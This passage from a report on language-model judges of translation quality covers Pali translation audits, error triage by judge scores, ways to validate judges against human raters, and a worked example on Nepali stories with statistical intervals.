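Choosing models from different developers did little to help. The correlation between errors was 0.60 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 0.44 for the two OpenAI models. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.46. We don't know how much judges' errors overlap for Korean idioms or Sinhala grammar, but the overlap could easily be larger because literal reading is such a common mistake.

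Fu and Liu tested a majority vote of three open models on the translation task described earlier. With yes-or-no verdicts, the vote's kappa for consistency across languages was 0.07, slightly below that of the least consistent model (0.08). Across five tasks and two types of verdict, the vote was more consistent than the best of the three models in only two of ten comparisons. It was usually more consistent than the worst one, so it offers some protection to a user who doesn't know which model to trust.

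### Three judges and three human translations of Pali

Pali is a good test of these remedies because few people can check translations from it. In *From Outliers to Errors*, Metzger, Phophichit and Dhammahaso (2026) audited how Grok 4.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro translated 1,700 Pali passages into English. Each passage already had human translations by Bhikkhu Sujato, Thanissaro Bhikkhu and Bhikkhu Bodhi.

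The audit had two stages:

1. A program turned the English texts into embeddings and measured how far each candidate was from the average of the three human translations. It divided this distance by the human translations' own average distance from that point. The result, called drift, is 1 when the candidate is about as far from the average as the human translations are.
2. Three judges, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and Qwen3.6 Max, examined the 1,203 candidates with a drift above 1.5. They saw the Pali and all three references, and labelled each candidate as a valid variation, a minor error or a major error. The majority decided.

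The panel found 169 major errors, 169 minor errors and 865 valid variations. Major errors made up 8 percent of the candidates with a drift between 1.5 and 2, and 52 percent of those with a drift above 3.

The references can help a judge find some errors by comparing English texts. In the Pali, the daughters of Māra, the tempter in Buddhist tradition, promise to catch the Buddha and bring him under their father's power. One candidate translation reverses the roles by having them tell their father "we will bind you", but all three human translations have "him". Having several references also shows a judge how much variation is legitimate. The judges correctly accepted "beg" where the human translators wrote "seek alms" or "go for alms".

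To check the judges, one of the researchers, who has formal training in Pali, labelled 300 translations and found 15 major errors. The panel caught 10 of these and wrongly labelled five other translations as major errors. Qwen, the panel's best member, caught 11 on its own and wrongly labelled six others. With so few major errors, a difference of one is too small to show which did better, but the results don't suggest that voting helped. The panel also missed about half of all errors, mostly by accepting minor ones as valid.

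The researcher's sample included 200 translations with a drift below 1.5, and three of them had major errors. At the same rate, all 5,597 translations below the threshold would contain about 84 major errors. Checking the 18 percent with high drift would then find roughly two thirds of all major errors. This estimate is rough because it rests on only three errors and combines human labels with the panel's.

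### Choosing what an expert should check

Drift can't be measured for a passage that nobody has translated. In a separate study of triage, Metzger therefore tested ways to choose which translations to review without using a reference. DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen3.6 Plus and Grok 4.3 each translated 15,493 Pali passages, giving 46,479 translations. Metzger selected 3,000 of these, deliberately including many that looked risky.

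GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled the errors in this sample with the help of Sujato's translation, and by majority vote they found 207 major errors. Metzger, who has formal training in Pali, then labelled 500 of the 3,000 and found 91 major errors. The methods for choosing translations used no human translation.

#### Source novelty

One method scores each passage for source novelty, using only the Pali text. The score is high for passages with many rare words and rare character sequences, few stock phrases, and little similarity to other passages. A program puts these four measures on a common scale, adds the two for rarity, subtracts the other two, and divides the result by four.

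Metzger estimated that 2.9 percent of the translations had major errors. Reviewing the 20 percent from the most novel passages would find 48.7 percent of those errors, or about one for every 14 translations reviewed, compared with about one for every 34 in a random review. Adding a measure of how much each translation differed from the other two models' translations raised the share found to 60.6 percent.

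Novelty shows which passages are difficult, but not whether they are translated well. About three quarters of the translations reviewed would have no errors.

#### GEMBA scores

The best method was reference-free GEMBA scoring. Metzger averaged the scores of three judges and ranked the translations from worst to best. The first of two panels consisted of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which are generally considered stronger than the translating models. The second consisted of the translating models and Kimi K2.6, and no model scored its own work.

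The table shows how many major errors a reviewer would find by starting with the lowest scores.

| Sample | Translations reviewed | Found with stronger judges | Found with same-level judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 translations, labelled by models | 150 (5%) | 123 of 207 (59.4%) | 90 (43.5%) |
| | 300 (10%) | 169 (81.6%) | 127 (61.4%) |
| | 600 (20%) | 196 (94.7%) | 164 (79.2%) |
| 500 translations, labelled by Metzger | 25 (5%) | 22 of 91 (24.2%) | 17 (18.7%) |
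| | 50 (10%) | 43 (47.3%) | 33 (36.3%) |
| | 100 (20%) | 67 (73.6%) | 51 (56.0%) |

Much of the drop from 81.6 to 47.3 percent comes from the larger share of errors in the smaller sample. Fifty reviews can find at most 50 of the 91 errors, or 55 percent, and the reviewer would find 43. A fairer comparison is the chance that a translation with a major error scores worse than one without. For the stronger judges, this chance was 97 percent with the models' labels and 92 percent with Metzger's. For the same-level judges, it was 89 and 79 percent.

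The three stronger judges also produced the labels for the larger sample, so Metzger's labels are the better test. But they come from one person, and many of the 500 translations were chosen because they were hard to classify. Neither set of percentages predicts exactly what a reviewer would find in the whole collection.

The judges' average score was also better than their disagreement at separating translations with major errors from the rest. The average did so 97 percent of the time, compared with 81 percent for the gap between the highest and lowest of the three scores. Looking for disagreement can't reveal a misreading that the judges share.

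These results show that a judge can be useful even when the source language has few resources. However, the stronger judges probably know a fair amount of Pali, and their training data may have included published translations of these passages. They could do worse on a text that has never been translated. A user who already translates with the best available model has no stronger judge to use, and can expect results closer to those of the same-level panel.

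### What each remedy needs and adds

| Remedy | What it needs | Does it add knowledge of the source? |
|---|---|---|
| Training on text in the source language | A large amount of text and access to the model | Yes |
| Training on scored examples | Ratings of similar translations, preferably by people | Perhaps a little, but it mainly teaches scoring |
| A stronger judge | A model that knows the language better | Yes |
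| Repeated scores from one judge | More computing | No, it steadies the score |
| A panel of judges | Models with different gaps | Only where enough of them know what the others don't |
| Several reference translations | A translator for each version of each passage | Yes, for those passages |
| Source novelty | A large collection of source text | No, it finds difficult passages |
| Selective human review | An expert and a way to rank the translations | Yes, for the translations reviewed |

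Selective review uses an expert's time well only if the ranking puts translations with errors at the top of the review list. If all the judges miss a mistake, the translation gets a high score and the expert never sees it. In Metzger's larger sample, even the fifth of translations initially ranked safest had a major-error rate of 1.8 percent.

Where the same Buddhist terms recur, an expert may achieve more by writing reusable meanings than by correcting translations one at a time.

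## How can a judge be checked before its scores are used?

Selective review works only if the judge gives bad translations low scores. A judge may do this well for one source language and badly for another, so users need to check it on the source language and kind of text they have.

### What researchers check now

The survey *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* searched the ACL Anthology, a large archive of papers on language technology, and found 650 on language models as judges. Only 49 of them also mentioned multilingual or low-resource work, and 33 of those used a model to evaluate texts.

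The survey's paper-by-paper table lists 23 papers that compared the judge with people or with known labels. Fifteen of them did so in every language they used, although some gave only one figure for all the languages together. Three covered some of their languages, two covered only English, and three didn't specify which languages they covered. The other ten papers in the table made no such comparison, including studies in which models judged Nepali and Yorùbá texts. The survey's conclusion that researchers still validate judges mostly in English overstates what its table shows.

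Fifteen papers relied on a single family of models, and ten of these used only GPT models.

The survey makes four recommendations:

- Validate the judge in every language.
- Have people rate at least a small part of the data, and report who they were and how uncertain the results are.
- Check whether a simpler metric would do as well. Where references exist, chrF can reveal output in the wrong variety of a language.
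- Consider culture and subject matter as well as language.

A checklist for authors and reviewers includes separate questions about how well the model judges in each language and how well it performs other tasks in that language. It doesn't specify how many ratings are enough or how high agreement should be.

### Five checks

The studies described in earlier sections suggest five checks, which the table lists roughly from cheapest to most expensive.

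| Check | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions on expressions from the texts | Expressions the judge doesn't know | Poor grammar, and knowledge the judge has but doesn't use |
| A correct and a literal translation of the same sentence | Literality bias | Mistranslations that aren't literal |
| An unrelated source in place of the right one | A judge that ignores the source | Misreadings of single words or phrases |
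| Scores with and without a reference meaning | Scores that depended on a missing or wrong meaning | Mistakes in the rest of the sentence |
| Blind ratings by at least two bilingual people | Disagreement with people, whatever the cause | The cause, and any mistakes that people and the judge share |

These checks come from separate studies, and nobody seems to have tested them as a sequence. We don't know whether a judge that passes the first four is more likely to agree with human raters. The decision to use a judge should therefore depend on how well it agrees with the human ratings. The other checks can help explain a poor result and identify a remedy.

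The expressions should be a random sample from the texts that the judge will score, rather than from a dictionary, which contains many idioms that never appear in those texts. Each question needs a correct answer written by a human, which can also serve as the reference meaning in the fourth check.

Pairs of translations can test for other errors. *BabelJudge* (2026) describes a tool that damages a good answer in one of five ways, so the better answer is known without human ratings. It shows the judge each pair in both orders, because some judges favour whichever answer comes first. For translation, the damage could be removing a "not" or reversing who did what to whom.

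Human ratings are blind if the raters can't see the judge's scores, each other's ratings or the name of the translation system. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends choosing the items for human rating at random and adjusting the judge only on other data. A user who changes the judge's prompt after seeing the ratings needs new translations to test the change.

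### Screening judges without known answers

If no bilingual raters are available yet, a user can at least compare judges with each other. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) propose a six-stage procedure that brings in experts only at the end. They tested it on an AI coach for dental hygiene students, not on translation. Three locally run judges and two commercial ones scored 1,200 of the coach's responses on seven qualities, such as correctness and safety.

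1. Define what to measure and write a scoring guide.
2. Look for missing scores, scores outside the scale and judges that give every response the same score.
3. Compare the local judges with the commercial ones. A local judge stays if, on at least four of the seven qualities, its correlation with them is statistically indistinguishable from their correlation with each other.
4. Test whether any judge favours its own model family.
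5. Check whether the choice between two versions of the coach depends on the judge.
6. Have experts grade responses without seeing the judges' scores. Keep a judge if it agrees with them about as well as they agree with each other.

DeShong and colleagues carried out the first five stages and only proposed the sixth, for which they set no fixed threshold. Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B each passed the third stage on six qualities, while Granite-4.2-30B passed on one. The procedure also exposed practical faults, including 137 scores missing from Gemma's output.

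The third stage is easier to pass with less data. For example, Gemma's correlation for relevance was 0.16 below that of the commercial judges, but the margin of error ran from 0.36 below to 0.01 above, so Gemma counted as indistinguishable from them.

Checking judges by their agreement can also make the most accurate one look wrong. GPT-6.1 Sol reported invented claims in 39 responses where none of the other four judges did. It may have been too strict, or it may have detected something the others missed, and DeShong and colleagues can't tell which without an expert. Likewise, if only one judge on a panel understands the Korean idiom 걸음발 타다, its correct scores will look like errors.

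A judge can score consistently and still be inaccurate. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small, older models score 300 answers three times each. Llama-3-8B gave the same score all three times for 97.3 percent of the answers, but its scores had a correlation of only 0.275 with the average of nine people's ratings. The people agreed with each other almost perfectly, with an average correlation of 0.967, so unreliable human ratings can't explain the gap. The two models also agreed with each other (0.53) more than either agreed with the people. The answers weren't translations, but a judge of translations can also be consistently wrong, for example if it misreads an idiom the same way every time.

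### Why there is no general pass mark

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes comparing a judge with the people it would replace, because researchers have no established criterion for when a judge is good enough to replace them. At least three people rate 50 to 100 items. The test then leaves out one person at a time and checks whether the judge's ratings or that person's are closer to the ratings of the others. The judge passes if it does well enough against at least half of the people, with some allowance for its lower cost.

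This test requires the same people to rate every item. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, remove that requirement, which helps when each rater has time for only a few translations. Their test still needs at least three ratings per item:

1. Draw a random sample of items and three human ratings for each.
2. Measure how well the three ratings agree, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.
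3. Replace one of the three with the judge's rating and measure agreement again.
4. Repeat this many times. The judge passes if, in at least 95 percent of the samples, agreement stays within an allowed loss.

Agreement is allowed to fall by up to a tenth of the people's disagreement when the judge is included. If people agree at 0.60, their disagreement is 0.40, so the largest allowed fall is 0.04.

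A fixed pass mark would mislead because people agree more on some datasets than on others. On one set of restaurant reviews, people agreed at 0.72, and replacing one of them with Qwen3-14B raised agreement to 0.77, so the judge passed. On a set of image captions, people agreed at 0.87, and replacing one of them with Gemini 3.7 Flash lowered agreement to 0.85. Although 0.85 is higher than 0.77, this judge failed because the drop exceeded the allowed 0.013. Across 20 datasets, none of them for translation, judges passed in 71 of 201 cases with the standard prompt and in 95 with the best prompt for each.

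About 100 items were often enough for a judge that was more accurate than the people to pass the test. In simulations, 88 percent of such judges passed with 100 items, and 98 percent passed with 200.

Comparing a judge's scores with people's only makes sense if the people agree to some extent. Omar and colleagues recommend agreement of at least 0.2, because even random scores could pass when agreement was below 0.1. The Zulu ratings described earlier had a correlation of 0.25 between the two raters, so they would be an unreliable standard for any judge.

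#### Ranking systems and trusting single scores

The pass mark should also depend on what the scores are for. If the random error in a judge's score is typically 20 points, the error in the difference between two scores is about 28 points (20 × √2), so a 5-point gap between two translations means little. If the judge scores 400 translations from each of two systems, the error in the difference between their averages is about 1.4 points (28 / √400), so a 5-point gap between the averages is convincing.

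The survey lists a translation study by Lu and colleagues (2025). Judges in that study agreed with people on 83 to 88 percent of comparisons between systems, but on only about 51 to 55 percent of comparisons between single translations. The study used lower-resource languages, such as Assamese, only as target languages.

Averaging scores doesn't remove a bias that favours one system. If the judge prefers literal translations of idioms, a system that translates them literally will gain an advantage no matter how many sentences the judge scores.

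### An imaginary case: Nepali stories in English

A publisher has 2,000 sentences from Nepali stories, each translated into English by two systems. About 600 of the sentences contain an idiom, and System B translates idioms more literally than System A. The publisher wants to know which system is better and whether it can print high-scoring translations without review. The figures in this example are invented, except the statistical ranges, which are calculated from them.

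#### The knowledge test

The publisher tests the judge on 100 idioms chosen at random from the stories, and it gets 80 right. A different sample would probably have given a slightly different score. The 95 percent interval, a range that would contain the true figure in about 95 of 100 such tests, shows how large the uncertainty is. Metzger used the Wilson method to calculate such intervals for the Pali error rates. With *p* as the share correct, *n* as the number of questions and *z* = 1.96, the limits are:

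(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For 80 out of 100, the interval is about 71 to 87 percent.

Suppose the publisher had decided to use the judge without giving it meanings only if it could answer at least 75 percent of such questions correctly. The judge scored 80 percent, but the interval includes values below 75, so the test doesn't show whether the judge meets the requirement. If it got 320 out of 400 right, the interval would be 76 to 84 percent, just above the threshold. But people would then have to write 400 correct answers, and they could use the same work to supply the judge with meanings.

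#### Pairs, sources and meanings

For each of the 100 idioms, a translator takes a sentence that contains it and writes two English versions, one correct and one literal. The judge scores each version separately.

| Knowledge test | Correct version scores higher | Literal version scores as high or higher |
|---|---|---|
| Right (80 idioms) | 68 | 12 |
| Wrong (20 idioms) | 6 | 14 |

The judge prefers the correct version for 74 of the 100 idioms. In 12 of the 26 failures, it chose the right meaning from a list but didn't apply it, so the knowledge test alone would have missed them.

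Replacing the Nepali source with an unrelated sentence lowers the average score of good translations from 88 to 15. The judge therefore uses the source, though it may only be matching names and numbers. When given the reference meanings, it prefers the correct version for 94 of the 100 idioms, so supplying those meanings can fix most of its failures.

Giving the judge meanings for all 600 sentences also changes the ranking, from System B ahead by 3 points to System A ahead by 2. The judge's failures on idioms could easily account for System B's lead. If the judge scores the literal version of a misjudged idiom 30 points above the correct one, when it should score it 30 points below, the error is 60 points. If this affects 26 percent of the idioms and 30 percent of the sentences contain an idiom, the gap between the systems' averages could shift by up to 0.26 × 0.30 × 60, or about 4.7 points.

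#### Comparison with people

Two people who read Nepali and English rate 100 randomly chosen translations without seeing the judge's scores. The correlation between their ratings is 0.65. When the judge is not given the meanings, its scores have a correlation of 0.5 with each person's ratings.

To find the 95% confidence interval for a correlation *r* based on *n* translations, the publisher converts *r* to ½ ln((1 + *r*) / (1 − *r*)), adds and subtracts 1.96 / √(*n* − 3), and converts the results back. For a correlation of 0.5 from 100 translations, the converted value is 0.549 and the margin is 0.199, which gives an interval of about 0.34 to 0.63. With 30 translations, the interval would be about 0.17 to 0.73. The method is approximate, especially when many scores are the same.

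An interval of 0.34 to 0.63 is consistent with both a poor judge and one nearly as good as a person. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* gives a possible cut-off, though for the narrower purpose of using a judge's scores to supplement human ratings. It recommends at least 30 human ratings for each condition, and it advises improving the judge or discarding its scores if the squared correlation is below 0.2, which means a correlation below about 0.45. The publisher's result is above this cut-off, but the interval extends well below it. The publisher would need ratings of about 830 translations to show that a correlation of 0.5 is reliably above 0.45.

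Improving the judge is cheaper. The publisher adds the meanings and has the same people rate 100 new translations. The judge's correlation with each rater is now 0.62, with an interval of 0.48 to 0.73. The whole interval is above 0.45, and the judge agrees with each rater almost as well as the raters agree with each other. The publisher can therefore use the judge, with the meanings, to compare the systems, and it chooses System A.

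Printing high-scoring translations without review would be risky. In the new sample, the judge gave 60 translations a score of 80 or more, and the raters found serious errors in six of them. The interval for this error rate is about 5 to 20 percent. If 1,200 of System A's translations score 80 or more and have a similar error rate, between about 55 and 240 of them could contain serious errors. Even if the raters had found no errors in the 60 translations, the true rate could still be as high as 6 percent. The publisher decides to have people review every translation before printing, starting with those that scored lowest.

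### Choosing what to do

Other results would lead to other decisions.

| Pattern of results | What to do |
|---|---|
| The judge does well on idioms, its scores barely change when it gets the meanings, and it agrees with people about as well as they agree with each other | Use the judge alone |
| It fails on particular expressions but does well with their meanings | Use the judge with meanings |
| It misreads ordinary sentences too, but agrees well with people when it has a reference translation | Use the judge with references |
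| It does badly even with help, and a trained metric agrees better with people | Use the trained metric |
| Neither the judge nor the metric agrees well with people | Rely on people |
| The people barely agree with each other | Improve the instructions or find other raters, then test again |

A judge that is good enough to rank systems may still need human review of individual translations, as in the Nepali case. If a judge passes the first four checks but agrees poorly with people, the cause may be something those checks don't cover, such as grammar or how the judge uses the scale.

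Trained metrics need the same checks, since many of them also favour literal translations. Marmonier and colleagues warn against using standard reference-free metrics on text with many figurative expressions.

When experts review translations, even a few low scores from LLM judges can help them decide where to look. Metzger tried flagging a Pali translation if any of three strong judges gave it 60 or less. In the human-labelled sample, this flagged 111 of the 500 translations, including 69 of the 91 with major errors. The rule would flag a different share of an ordinary collection.

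People can also correct the overall result by rating a sample of the translations. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, describes a design in which the judge scores everything and people rate more of the kinds of item on which the judge's scores predict human ratings poorly. For the Nepali stories, that would probably mean rating a larger share of the sentences with idioms, then weighting the results so that those sentences don't count too heavily in the average.
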